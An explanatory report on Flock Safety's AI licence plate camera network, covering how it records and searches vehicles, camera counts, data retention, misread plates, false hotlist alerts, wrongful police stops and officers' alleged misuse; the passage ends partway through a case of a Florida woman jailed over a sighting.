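# Flock Safety's AI camera network: how it tracks vehicles and people, and how police have misused it

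## What Flock Safety is and what was reported in June 2026

Flock Safety is an American surveillance company based in Atlanta. Its main product is the automated licence plate reader, a roadside camera that logs every passing vehicle. Garrett Langley, who is still chief executive, founded the company in 2017 with Paige Todd and Matt Feury. Flock leases its devices to police departments, towns, homeowner associations and businesses, along with access to the software that stores and sorts what the cameras record.

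Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology (OPB, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, 2026). The company was valued at $8.4 billion in April 2026 and had around 1,600 employees before it began cutting jobs that October (Gibbs, *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*, 2026). Flock told Axios that its cameras aided about 1 million police investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026).

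### What a plate reader does

An automated licence plate reader, or ALPR, is a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and stores the time and place. Each stored record of a vehicle passing a camera is called a sighting. An officer can run a query by typing in a plate, and the system returns the times and places at which cameras recorded that car. The software also automatically compares every new sighting with a hotlist, which is a list of wanted plates, and alerts officers when one matches. According to a paper on Flock by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the company checks plates against state police lists and the FBI's main crime database, and private camera owners can create their own hotlists.

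Flock's standard plate reader, the Falcon, takes roughly six to twelve still images of every vehicle that passes, whether or not the driver has done anything wrong, according to a ZDNET guide that beSpacific excerpted. The Falcon does not detect speed, although plate readers are easy to mistake for speed cameras.

Flock's software turns each picture into a database entry, so an officer can type in a plate and get a month of one car's sightings from many cameras. With traditional closed-circuit television (CCTV), somebody has to look through the footage to find a particular car, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. Flock's network looks small beside the nearly 950,000 CCTV cameras in London, a comparison made in Jalopnik's *How Do Flock Cameras Work?*, but camera numbers alone are misleading because they don't reflect how easily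 police can search the images.

"A car drives by, we take a picture," Langley told a Los Angeles television station in July 2026, adding that it was a static picture. 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* disputed this, citing the company's repeated announcements that its plate readers could do video.

### What Flock sells

The product menu on Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team*, from December 2026, and the longer outline in BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* give roughly this catalogue:

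- Plate readers, chiefly the solar-powered Falcon, which sends its images over the mobile phone network.
- Condor video cameras, which can turn, tilt and zoom, and can automatically follow people and vehicles.
- Drones, which fly from a dock to the place of an emergency call or an alert.
- Raven audio sensors, which listen for gunshots and certain other sounds.
- Mobile security trailers, which carry cameras to car parks and events.
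- FreeForm, a tool for querying images with a description in ordinary language.
- FlockOS, a dashboard that brings the cameras, sensors and drones together on one screen.
- Nova, an investigation tool that joins sightings to police files and public records.

Flock's plate readers also record a car's visible traits, such as its make, colour, dents, stickers and roof rack. Flock calls these traits a "vehicle fingerprint", and an officer can use them to find a car without knowing its plate.

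### The June 2026 reports

In June 2026, five consumer technology and motoring sites (TechSpot, SlashGear, BGR, Engadget and Jalopnik) ran articles on Flock that relied mostly on reporting by others. Their main source was 404 Media, a technology news outlet that had been covering Flock since at least May 2025. Its June article, *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*, drew on court records that the outlet had obtained.

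At least 18 officers had faced arrest, dismissal or investigation over alleged misuse, according to a widely quoted count in TechSpot's *Flock AI cameras allegedly used by police to stalk ex-girlfriends and partners*, published on 12 June. The article combined 404 Media's work with local coverage from Florida, Wisconsin and Kansas. Later that month, Engadget wrote of "dozens" of documented instances and credited 404 Media, which wrote "more than a dozen" in its own summary.

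SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* was mostly about the equipment. It described how a standard Falcon covers two lanes and captures cars moving at over 60 miles an hour, how police can find vehicles that travel together, and how FreeForm can search for a person by clothing. BGR covered the whole product line, as well as misuse, immigration enforcement and racial bias, with material from 404 Media, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Institute for Justice (a public-interest law firm). It also credited Flock with logging every query and requiring a stated reason. Both articles rely heavily on Flock's own marketing to describe what the products can do. The claim that the network records far more than plates is hard to dispute because the company advertises it.

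Flock says it did not design its cameras to look for people, read faces or "track individuals". Jalopnik's explainer called this a distinction without a difference, because a car's owner is probably in it. That is a fair objection to the claim about tracking individuals. Jalopnik's evidence does not support its further suggestion that the cameras seem to be gathering biometric data. It based this on Flock's statement that it stores criminal justice information, which can include biometric data, on a secure government cloud. But that category covers nearly everything police rely on, including hotlists of stolen cars, so storing it is not evidence of face scanning.

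Engadget's coverage was the broadest. Besides Flock's products and their misuse, it covered wrongful stops in Colorado, the difficulty cities have in leaving their contracts, and security flaws found by the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan. Engadget also drew on earlier reporting. 404 Media had shown in December 2025 that live feeds from at least 60 Condor cameras were open to anyone on the internet, and had also reported that Flock used cameras in a children's gymnastics room for sales demonstrations.

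The television station Atlanta News First and its national partner InvestigateTV ran a separate investigation. KWQC (2026), a station that carried it, wrote in its 15 June summary that Flock says its cameras do not track people, but that officers in its own training material follow suspects "from location to location to location". In the longer quotation from the same investigation in Durden's *Utterly Flocked* (2026), the instructor is talking about "tracking that vehicle", so the line is weaker evidence about people on foot than the summary suggests. A second training clip, about following "your suspect's movements", is stronger evidence. Josh Thomas, Flock's chief communications officer, answered that the system captures separate points in time and does not monitor anyone continuously. This is accurate for a fixed plate reader, though with enough cameras the points make up a route. Atlanta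 News First also acknowledged, at the start of its description of the podcast episode *Flock cameras track everyone for 30 days. Who’s watching the watchers?* (2026), that the cameras help police solve serious crimes.

### How many cameras there are

Published camera counts in 2026 ranged from about 76,000 to well over 120,000, and much of the difference comes from people counting different things. Rawlins-Wilson (2026) explains in *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* that neither Flock nor its competitors publish a list of camera locations. The total also changes as some cities remove cameras and others install them.

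SlashGear and Jalopnik both gave a figure of more than 80,000 Flock cameras, which was probably out of date by then. 404 Media had reported the same number in August 2025, in *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, but there it meant the cameras that Customs and Border Protection had been querying, not every camera Flock had.

Other figures come from DeFlock, a map that the Colorado activist Will Freeman runs and volunteers fill in. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the map had more than 76,000 plate readers in February. Durden gave a figure of over 88,000 in mid-June and called them all Flock cameras, but DeFlock maps every make, so the figure may include some from competitors. By 20 August the map had 133,607 readers, of which 82%, or around 110,000, were Flock's, according to Rawlins-Wilson. The near-doubling in six months reflects volunteers' mapping more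 than growth in the network, since a camera is added to the map when somebody notices it.

In late June, Engadget reported over 100,000 license plate readers of all makes, the vast majority from Flock. A day later, The Next Web's *Flock’s surveillance cameras are spreading fast across the US* (2026) opened by attributing more than 100,000 cameras to Flock alone, though it cited Engadget correctly a few lines later. The opening claim turned out to be true. In August, Flock said it had over 120,000 cameras, and both Axios and Capelouto (2026), in *Flock tightens guardrails*, reported that figure.

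Flock's opponents have provided a good check on that number. The security researcher Joshua Michael downloaded Flock's device records in December 2025, using an access token that required no login. Some people then claimed that the network was twice as large as Flock admitted. DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, went through the file and found 123,638 plate readers in service (*Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right*, 2026). The larger totals had included 41,281 devices that were only planned and 18,939 that Flock had already retired. The site also compared the 123,638 with the 115,062 Flock readers that volunteers had mapped by September 2026, and concluded that residents had found about 93% of the fleet. That percentage is rough because the two counts are nine months apart. Sherman (2026), in *The Staggering Number Of Flock Cameras That Dot US Highways*, gave a lower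 count for that same month, 104,883 Flock cameras in 49 states.

The best estimate is somewhat over 120,000 Flock plate readers in the second half of 2026, out of at least 140,000 of all makes. These totals exclude Flock's other devices, and the December 2025 records listed 13,231 Condor cameras and 15,807 Raven sensors in service.

Flock says its network performs over 20 billion vehicle scans a month. Across 120,000 cameras, that is roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day. The total is believable because SlashGear's figures for Oakland, California, where 293 plate readers logged more than 638 million reads in 2025, work out to just under 6,000 per reader per day. One trip can produce many scans, so the number of separate trips is smaller. *Flock was founded in Atlanta* (Rose and Hurley, 2026) describes a man whose six-mile drive home from work takes him past 22 cameras, which could add 22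 scans to the total.

### From the first disputes to December 2026

- June 2024: a judge in Norfolk, Virginia, ruled that police there needed a warrant to use Flock location data as evidence.
- May 2025: 404 Media reported that local police were running queries for Immigration and Customs Enforcement.
- By June 2025: Denver's city council had declined to renew its contract and Flock had sent DeFlock a cease-and-desist letter, according to ACPC's *Flock Safety* (2025).
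- August 2025: Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.
- December 2025: 404 Media and Jordan made the exposed Condor feeds public.
- February 2026: a Super Bowl advertisement for the doorbell company Ring set off a backlash that ended its planned partnership with Flock.
- June 2026: the reports on misuse and on the tracking of people appeared.
- July 2026: 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* described hundreds of police queries for people by their appearance.
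- 4 August 2026: The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an analysis of officers' alleged stalking through plate readers of several makes.
- 13 August 2026: Flock cut its standard retention period, the time it keeps a sighting, from 30 days to seven and announced new checks on queries.
- October 2026: Flock shrank its staff through voluntary departures, and three members of Congress introduced a Ban Flock Act.
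- 2 December 2026: news broke that Flock was laying off 28% of its staff, in Primack (2026), in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*.

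## How a passing car becomes a searchable record, with or without its plate

Suppose a white pickup with a ladder rack drives past a Falcon plate reader. The truck's motion triggers the camera (Flock Safety, 2025), which takes a burst of six to twelve stills, usually of the rear of the vehicle. Engadget reports that the Falcon is a small computer running a modified version of Android. It keeps the pictures only briefly before sending them to Amazon's government cloud, according to Flock Safety's *LPR Policy*.

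Most of the processing happens in the cloud, where machine learning software identifies the characters on the plate and analyses the rest of the vehicle, according to a Flock Safety product data sheet. *Video-Based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (Parsa, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that plate readers traditionally find the plate in the picture, cut it into separate characters and recognise each one. Newer neural networks can read the whole plate in one step.

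Flock has described its method only in outline. The company trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states and retrains them weekly, according to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Each reading gets a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, cites testimony that Flock's cameras capture 97% of cars and read 93% of plates accurately. The cars they miss are typically hidden behind another car. Lieberman (2026), in *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR*, an article on Flock's website, reports over 99% capture in clear or rainy weather and over 96% accuracy in reading plates, but does not explain how Flock measured this. If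 both reading rates refer to whole plates, multiplying capture by reading accuracy gives about 90% on the older figures and 95% on the newer ones, so roughly 500 to 1,000 of every 10,000 passing vehicles would leave no correct plate in the database.

The resulting record combines the plate, time and place with the vehicle's visible traits, including details such as a missing hubcap, according to *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?* (Colwell, 2026). The ZDNET guide that beSpacific excerpted also lists the direction of travel.

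The system then compares the plate and its issuing state with the hotlists. Langley says it discards low-confidence readings before alerting officers, who are supposed to check the plate themselves before stopping anyone, since misreadings still get through. The pickup in this example isn't on a hotlist, so nobody receives an alert, but the system still stores the sighting.

### How software recognises a make, a colour or a ladder rack

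Software usually learns to recognise such traits from labelled examples. People label thousands of pictures ("pickup", "white", "ladder rack"), and training adjusts a neural network until its output matches their labels. The network then scores each possible label for a new picture, and the system stores the most likely ones. Flock hired some of its labellers abroad through the freelancing site Upwork, according to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, which drew on training material the company had accidentally exposed.

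Makes and models are harder to recognise than plates. Parsa and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models on video from handheld phones and cameras on moving vehicles. Their best results were 92% for plates and 67% for make and model on phone footage from a Texas campus, and 83% and 61% on a public dataset. A fixed camera that photographs every vehicle from the same angle should do better, so these percentages are a poor guide to Flock's accuracy. But Flock's system is probably also better at recognising plates than makes and models, because plates are designed to be legible and many cars look alike.

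Perhaps for that reason, Flock's lists of filters usually include a vehicle's make but not its model. Lieberman, for example, lists make, body type, colour, decals, bumper stickers, back racks, top racks, toolboxes, temporary plates and missing plates. It is less clear whether officers can filter by dents. Flock Safety's *Vehicle Fingerprint Technology*, an older page, offered "damage" and "alterations" as filters. Lieberman's list has neither, although officers can still describe damage in a FreeForm query.

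Flock has more recently called the vehicle fingerprint a "vehicle signature", and its data sheet overstates by describing each one as unique. Unlike a human fingerprint, which identifies one person, "white Ford pickup with a top rack" fits many trucks. An officer can use the traits to narrow down a list, but then has to look at the pictures.

### Matching the same vehicle across cameras

Labels can't tell apart two white pickups of the same make with the same rack. Researchers study this problem as vehicle re-identification, which means recognising one particular vehicle in pictures from different cameras.

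The usual method turns each picture into a vector, a long list of numbers that fixes a point in a space with many dimensions. During training, the network receives pictures in threes: two of the same vehicle (a and p) and one of a different vehicle (n). If f(x) is the vector for picture x, and d is the distance between two vectors, training pushes the network towards

d(f(a), f(p)) + m < d(f(a), f(n)),

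where m is a safety margin. In other words, pictures of the same vehicle should end up closer together than pictures of different vehicles. To find a vehicle in a new picture, the system computes that picture's vector and returns the stored pictures whose vectors lie nearest. It needs neither a plate nor a label.

How well software can match pictures of the same vehicle depends heavily on the angle. *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading methods, scoring each by how near the top of the results it ranked the true matches. A score of 100% meant that every true match ranked above every wrong one. On the larger of two datasets, all three methods scored over 99% when the pictures showed the same side of the vehicle and the network had trained on that type of vehicle. Scores fell to 80–84% for types missing from the training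 data, including pickups, and to 50–57% when the network also had to match a front view to a rear view.

Two rear views of a car can share a sticker or a scratch, whereas a front view and a rear view share little beyond colour and general shape. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) describes a related test from a moving car with one camera facing forwards and another facing backwards. AI models saw a vehicle recorded by the forward camera and had to pick it out from at least three candidates in a later picture from the backward camera, which showed it from a very different angle. The best model was right 76.6% of the time, and people were right 92.2% of the time on the same cropped pictures. Comparing colours alone gave 47.6%, against 17.8% for guessing. A police search across a city would involve far more candidates, so these results probably overstate how well the technology would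 work there.

Flock is in a good position to do this sort of matching because its cameras mostly photograph vehicles from behind, which makes them easier to compare, and it has many images of American pickups to train on. It is less clear whether Flock compares vectors. The best evidence is a 2020 Flock Group patent, *System and method for object based query of video content*, which lists Langley and Feury as inventors. It describes software that calculates "fingerprint data" for each object in a video and compares it with data from other frames and other cameras. That sounds much like re-identification, but companies patent many things they never build.

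Flock has also sold a feature that lets officers upload a picture of a vehicle from any source, such as a doorbell camera or a phone, and check whether Flock's cameras have photographed it. Government Technology reported that the package containing the feature cost between $2,500 and $5,000 a year. The feature could rely on vectors, or it could read the plate and traits from the uploaded picture and look those up. Flock's own material documents the stored labels, but vector matching is a plausible inference from the research.

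### What officers can look for

The simplest query is a full plate. Officers can also enter a partial or temporary plate and limit the results by time and place, according to another Flock Safety data sheet. If a witness missed two characters of a plate but knows their positions, there are at most 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible plates, and very few of those will be on white pickups in the same town.

An officer without any part of a plate can filter by traits alone. According to the Norfolk brief, officers who have found a car by its plate can also use its traits to look for more pictures in which the camera failed to read the plate. Traits can trigger alerts too, since the Flock Safety data sheet lists vehicle fingerprint matches among the events officers can be notified about.

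FreeForm replaces the fixed filters with a text box. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* introduces it as an enhancement to the vehicle fingerprint, and the company's *Flock FreeForm* gives "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as a sample query. Flock doesn't explain the mechanism there. A common approach is to train a network on captioned pictures so that a sentence and a picture that fits it get similar vectors. Such a system can then rank pictures by how close their vectors are to the vector for the officer's sentence, even if nobody labeled bumper damage.

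Press accounts differ on which cameras FreeForm covers, and Flock's product page is the better source. According to that page, vehicle results come from plate readers as well as video cameras, and only results for people depend on video. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which summarises how WIRED reconstructed the query screen from Flock's code, says that free-form queries need a full video camera. WIRED also found that officers can rate results for relevance and accuracy, and that the system uses those ratings to refine its results.

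Like Flock, its competitor Motorola Solutions now lets users search for a vehicle by describing it in ordinary language. Motorola concedes that its standard search tool was limited to "rigid fields" for make, model and colour.

Police can also search by how vehicles move. The Norfolk brief describes Convoy Analysis, which finds cars that cameras have repeatedly recorded in the same places at around the same times. The ACLU quotes Flock's promise to "uncover vehicles frequently seen together" and mentions a separate tool for finding vehicles seen in multiple locations. Police investigating three burglaries could use this second tool to find vehicles that passed near all three. Both tools are bound to flag some innocent people, such as neighbours who look like a convoy because they leave for work at the same time. Norfolk had not bought Convoy Analysis, but the brief cites testimony that officers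 can make the same connections by going through the sightings by hand.

Flock is also developing OS Investigate, a tool that lets police look for patterns of movement without a plate, a name or a description, according to *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, an August 2026 article in The Next Web on another WIRED investigation. One ready-made prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another looks for likely witnesses by finding the vehicles that cameras recorded most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. Flock told WIRED that it was still building the tool with a small group of police partners and that the features might change before any wider release.

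### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show why trait queries are useful. Suppose a town's cameras record 10,000 vehicle passes in an hour, and a witness to a burglary remembers a white pickup with a ladder rack. If 4% of the passes are by white pickups, filtering by colour and body type leaves 400. If 5% of those pickups have a ladder rack, filtering for the rack leaves 20 pictures, which an officer can look through in a few minutes.

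This assumes that the software never makes a mistake. If it recognises each of the three traits correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the burglar's truck has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of passing all three filters and appearing in the results.

On average, about 15 of the 20 real matches would remain. Suppose the software also reports a rack on 2% of the 380 white pickups that don't have one. After the colour and body type filters, that adds about six wrong trucks. The officer then gets about 21 results instead of 20, which looks reasonable, so they may not notice that five of the right trucks are missing.

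Dropping the ladder rack filter raises the chance of keeping the burglar's truck in the results to 81%, but leaves over 300 pictures to check. The chance also rises if the truck passes more than one camera. With two cameras and independent errors, the chance that at least one picture of the truck gets through all three filters is about 93%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a rack that is hard to see in one picture will often be hard to see in the next.

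Flock's FreeForm page quotes an operator in the Elk Grove police department who used to look through as many as 6,000 hits and can now have "3 cars pop up". It is unclear from the quotation how often the right car is among the three.

### How long a sighting lasts

Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, but the new default "applies only to new law enforcement customers", according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). Existing customers keep the period they already had. Since 30 days had been the default for nine years, it is probably still the most common period.

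Customers can choose a different retention period, subject to state law. In June 2026, police in Fort Collins asked the city council to choose 30, 21, 14 or seven days, or any other period it preferred (Swoboda and McCambridge, 2026, *Flock Retention and Data Sharing*).

When the retention period ends, an automatic rule in Amazon's storage system deletes the sighting. Colwell says nobody, including Flock and Amazon, can recover it afterwards, and that independent auditors test the process every year. There are exceptions for legal holds and for records that a customer must preserve. Flock has announced an Evidence Mode, which lets detectives keep particular data for an active investigation. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* welcomed the shorter default as a possible improvement, but argued that its effect will depend on how much data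 Evidence Mode keeps.

Flock has justified the seven days in two slightly different ways. Langley wrote that over 90% of queries "without a full plate" take place within a week, while the ACLU quotes a Flock statement that roughly 90% of all queries do. Both could be true, but either way about a tenth of the queries look further back, and some of those matter. The Virginia Association of Chiefs of Police's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Success Stories from Virginia* describes a stolen trailer case in which officers had a photo of the suspect's vehicle but no plate number. They went through the full 30 days of sightings and found that the suspect had been using several fake or stolen plates. The association collected these cases to argue against shorter retention, so it had an incentive to pick the strongest ones, but this one is still a good example of what trait queries can do that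 plate queries can't.

### What a month of sightings shows about a driver

Norfolk's cameras recorded one of the two drivers who sued the city 475 times and the other 325 times over four months in 2025, or roughly four and three times a day, according to Courthouse News. The pictures were a few miles and 40 to 50 minutes apart, according to WHRO (2026). The judge, who ruled for the city in January 2026, wrote that this left sizable gaps in the record of the drivers' movements.

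A sighting doesn't establish who was driving, who else was in the car or where it stopped. A day without sightings could mean that the car stayed at home, that it kept to streets without cameras or that the software misread its plate.

But police can often infer what a car did between sightings. If two cameras are ten minutes apart and the white pickup takes 70 minutes to travel between them, it probably stopped for about an hour on the way. If the only likely destinations on that stretch are a clinic and a church, the two sightings reveal something quite personal. The Institute for Justice similarly argued that police can look up a car's registration to find its likely driver, and that even sparse records show people's routines because most people have regular habits.

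The size of the gaps varies widely from place to place. For Cardinal News' *I drove 300 miles in rural Virginia* (2025), a journalist drove through areas where 15 police agencies had nearly 50 cameras in total, or at most about one for every six miles of the trip. The commuter whom Rose and Hurley described passes 22 cameras in six miles.

Where cameras are placed matters as much as how many there are. According to the Norfolk brief, the city's police mapped violent crime and calls for service, chose intersections that suspects were likely to use, and tried to leave no route around the cameras. They also covered the roads into and out of the city. As a result, the gaps in coverage are mostly within neighbourhoods, and it is hard to drive far without being recorded.

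The retention period determines how much of a routine police can see. If the pickup makes its hour-long stop every Tuesday, 30 days of sightings will include four or five stops, but seven days will include only one, which an officer couldn't distinguish from a one-time errand.

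## Misread plates, false alerts and wrongful stops

Police have stopped innocent drivers because software misread a plate, a hotlist was wrong or out of date, or an officer took a sighting as proof of a crime. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists 37 incidents since 2018. Of these, 36 were stops or accusations, and 28 of those involved Flock cameras. The remaining entry is a city's count of false alerts.

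The institute analysed the first 27 cases and blamed machine errors for about a third of them and human errors for the rest. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before noticing the mistake. The share is probably lower among wrongful stops in general, because the institute relied on press reports and court records, and stops at gunpoint are more likely to make the news. The institute's total is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out stops that never reached the press or the courts.

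### Misread characters

In April 2024, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch in his red Dodge Ram because a Flock camera had read the 7 on his plate as a 2, producing a match with a stolen vehicle. They ordered him out at gunpoint, then set a dog on him as he was getting down on the ground because they thought he was about to run, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*. He needed hospital treatment and spent several hours in a cell before police accepted that the truck was his. Da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* reports that he later received a $35,000 settlement. Officers would probably have caught the error if they had compared the photograph with the hotlist entry or read the plate from behind the truck.

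In February 2026, another one-digit error led officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, to handcuff a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back of the car.

Plate readers often confuse 0 with O and 2 with 7, and dirt or a plate frame can hide part of a character. Even when the software reads every character correctly, it can match the wrong car, because plates from different states or of different types can have the same characters. In 2023, deputies in Sedgwick County, Kansas, held a couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera failed to distinguish a temporary plate from a permanent one, according to the Institute for Justice.

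### How often alerts are wrong

Flock has claimed accuracy rates from 93% to 99% at different times. In 2021 IPVM, a trade publication that tests surveillance equipment, found errors in about 10% of readings, but Flock disputed the result. That test is too old to be good evidence of how accurate Flock's current software is. The more recent figures come from police records of the system's use on real streets, but they cover alerts rather than all readings.

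The Roseville Police Department in California analysed 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024. The cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%), and the other 416 were correct. Carscoops (2026) reports that Business Insider obtained the records, which include emails showing Flock engineers working on recurring errors. Flock blamed the older hardware and unusual mounting of the cameras, which Roseville's police had relied on for two years. If Flock is right, other cities may have fewer misreads.

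Police in Roseville, California, found that 29% of their Flock alerts were correct. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* wrongly applied that figure to all plate readings in its full headline. The cameras also read many plates that never produced an alert, and the police analysis doesn't show how many of those readings were right.

### Why most alerts can be false

Few passing cars are wanted, so even a small rate of wrong matches among the rest can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a city's cameras make 10 million scans, 1 in 10,000 passing cars is wanted, and 1 in 4,000 innocent cars wrongly matches a hotlist. If the system catches every wanted car, police get about 1,000 true alerts and 2,500 false ones, so 71% of the alerts are false.

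In general, if w is the share of cars that are wanted and m is the chance that an innocent car wrongly matches, then

share of alerts that are false = m(1 − w) / (m(1 − w) + w).

False matches are much rarer than misreadings because most misread plates don't match any plate on a hotlist. If the software misreads 5% of plates, and one in 200 of those misreadings matches a listed plate, the false match rate is the 1 in 4,000 used here. So even if a camera reads 95% of plates correctly, most of its alerts could be false.

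Halving the rate of wrong matches would still leave 56% of alerts false. At the original error rate, 96% of alerts would be false if wanted cars were ten times rarer, at 1 in 100,000. The same camera can therefore produce a much higher share of false alerts in a quiet suburb than in a city with many stolen cars.

The huge totals of misread plates in some coverage also don't measure how many drivers are at risk of a stop, since nearly all of those errors match no plate on a hotlist. The Institute for Justice calculated well over a billion wrong readings a month from Flock's 93% accuracy figure and its 20 billion monthly scans. Jalopnik gave 200 million, which is what 99% accuracy would imply.

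Flock could reduce false alerts by requiring a higher level of confidence in each reading before sending an alert, but it would then miss more of the cars police are looking for. Roseville's cameras already had this problem too, failing to alert police to some wanted vehicles, according to Jalopnik.

### Checking the photograph

The Roseville Police Department says none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the picture with the hotlist plate, then asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car. Officers who find the car must read the physical plate and confirm it with the dispatcher before stopping anyone. The claim is based on the department's own records, but it is believable because 1,427 alerts in two years is only about two a day.

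Oakland's cameras produced more than 1.09 million hotlist alerts in 2025, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Over 620,000 of them, or about 1,700 a day, were for stolen vehicles or plates. Officers left some of the stolen-vehicle alerts switched off. Roseville's procedure would be very hard to follow at that volume, so a promise that a human checks every alert means little unless we know how many alerts there are.

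### Wrong and outdated hotlists

Comparing the photograph with the hotlist doesn't help when the hotlist is wrong. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) provides the best measurement of this problem. It covers August and September 2025, when the department's Flock, Motorola and Axon cameras made more than 210.5 million reads. In 161 cases, officers confirmed an alert matched the plate but then learned the car wasn't stolen. Many of these plates had stayed on a hotlist after police recovered the car.

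Over the same period the department recovered 337 stolen cars and made 74 arrests with the help of plate readers, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Roughly one car was wrongly listed as stolen for every two recovered. 404 Media wrote that police had pulled over all 161 drivers, but the passage it quotes from the review doesn't include the number of stops. Police took no action on 4,575 of the 5,911 different plates that produced alerts.

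The Los Angeles police blamed the error on other agencies and owners being slow to clear plates from the lists. The error is dangerous whatever its cause, because officers often respond to these alerts with "high-risk" stops, calling for backup and air support and ordering the driver out of the car.

In a typical reporting period in Oak Park, Illinois, a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems, according to the Institute for Justice. The institute knew of no other place that regularly publishes such figures.

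An incomplete hotlist entry can put many cars under suspicion at once. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked the motoring journalist Joel Feder for days, then detained him and his wife in a car park. Feder was test-driving a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM. Los Angeles police had a report of stolen plates numbered 34 03 DTM, but the entry in Flock's system listed only 34 DTM, according to the account quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026). With two digits missing, the entry matched up to 100 plates, and many of Jaguar Land Rover's press cars have plates with that pattern. An officer told Feder that police were tracking four others around Minnesota that week.

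Flock replied that its software had worked as intended. Police often start with only part of a plate, so the system alerts them to any plate containing the listed characters, and Flock trains officers to check the rest. But the system treated an entry with digits left out by mistake the same way. Anyone who compared the photograph with the original theft report would still have seen that the middle digits were different.

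Police in Nebraska stopped another motoring journalist, Tim Esterdahl, for 90 minutes after the same kind of match, as he described in Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). The vehicle identification number would normally show whether a car was stolen, but the police database couldn't verify the number of his press car, which belonged to the manufacturer.

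### A driver who couldn't get off the list

Police repeatedly pulled over Kyle Dausman of Cherry Hills Village, near Denver, though his plate was valid and he had done nothing wrong. Landes's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops* reports that a clerk had confused his plate with a similar one in a state database. From then on, Flock's cameras reported his truck as linked to an outstanding warrant. Futurism's *Model Citizen* quotes Dausman as saying he couldn't "really use my truck in any fashion".

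The local police couldn't take him off the list because they didn't control the state database, and only a correction there could stop the alerts. The photograph didn't help because his plate matched the one on the hotlist. To catch the error, officers would have had to compare the driver or the truck with the original warrant.

Engadget attributed repeated stops in Colorado to cameras that confused zeros with the letter O. In at least one case, that of a 76-year-old woman, the one-character error was in a police database, according to Guessing Headlights' *Colorado Grandma Keeps Getting Pulled Over*, although the article's headline also blamed the cameras. A more accurate camera would have matched her plate to the incorrect entry more reliably.

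### A sighting treated as proof

On 27 September 2025, Sergeant Jamie Milliman of the Columbine Valley police in Colorado came to Chrisanna Elser's door and accused her of stealing a $25 parcel from a porch in the nearby town of Bow Mar. Cameras had recorded her Rivian truck driving through Bow Mar around the time of the theft. Milliman told her he had tracked the truck for a month and had video of her taking the parcel, but refused to show it to her. "I wouldn't come here if I weren't 100% sure," he said, according to ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026).

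Elser offered footage from the truck's cameras and location data from her phone. Milliman declined both and gave her a criminal summons that included Flock pictures of the truck. She later worked out that she was at a tailor's having a gown fitted at the time of the theft. Police voided the summons on 15 October, after she sent them her evidence.

The Flock pictures showed that Elser's truck had been in town, which she never denied, but not who was on the porch. Doorbell footage of the theft shows a woman who doesn't look like Elser and who ran away on foot, according to the federal lawsuit Elser filed in October 2026. She is suing Flock, the two towns, Milliman and his police chief for negligence, invasion of privacy and unlawful search, among other claims.

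Lindsey Isaacs, a 23-year-old from Palm Coast, Florida, spent 13 days in jail after police connected her car to a crash that had killed three people. On the night of 4 October 2025, a Dodge Durango hit a car and a motorcycle on Interstate 4 and drove off. A witness described it as black. Isaacs owned a black Durango, and a camera had recorded it three miles west of the crash two minutes earlier, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest*. The Florida Highway Patrol used plate readers to trace the car to her home within hours, and troopers impounded it. They arrested her in April 2026 on eight felony charges, including three of vehicular homicide.

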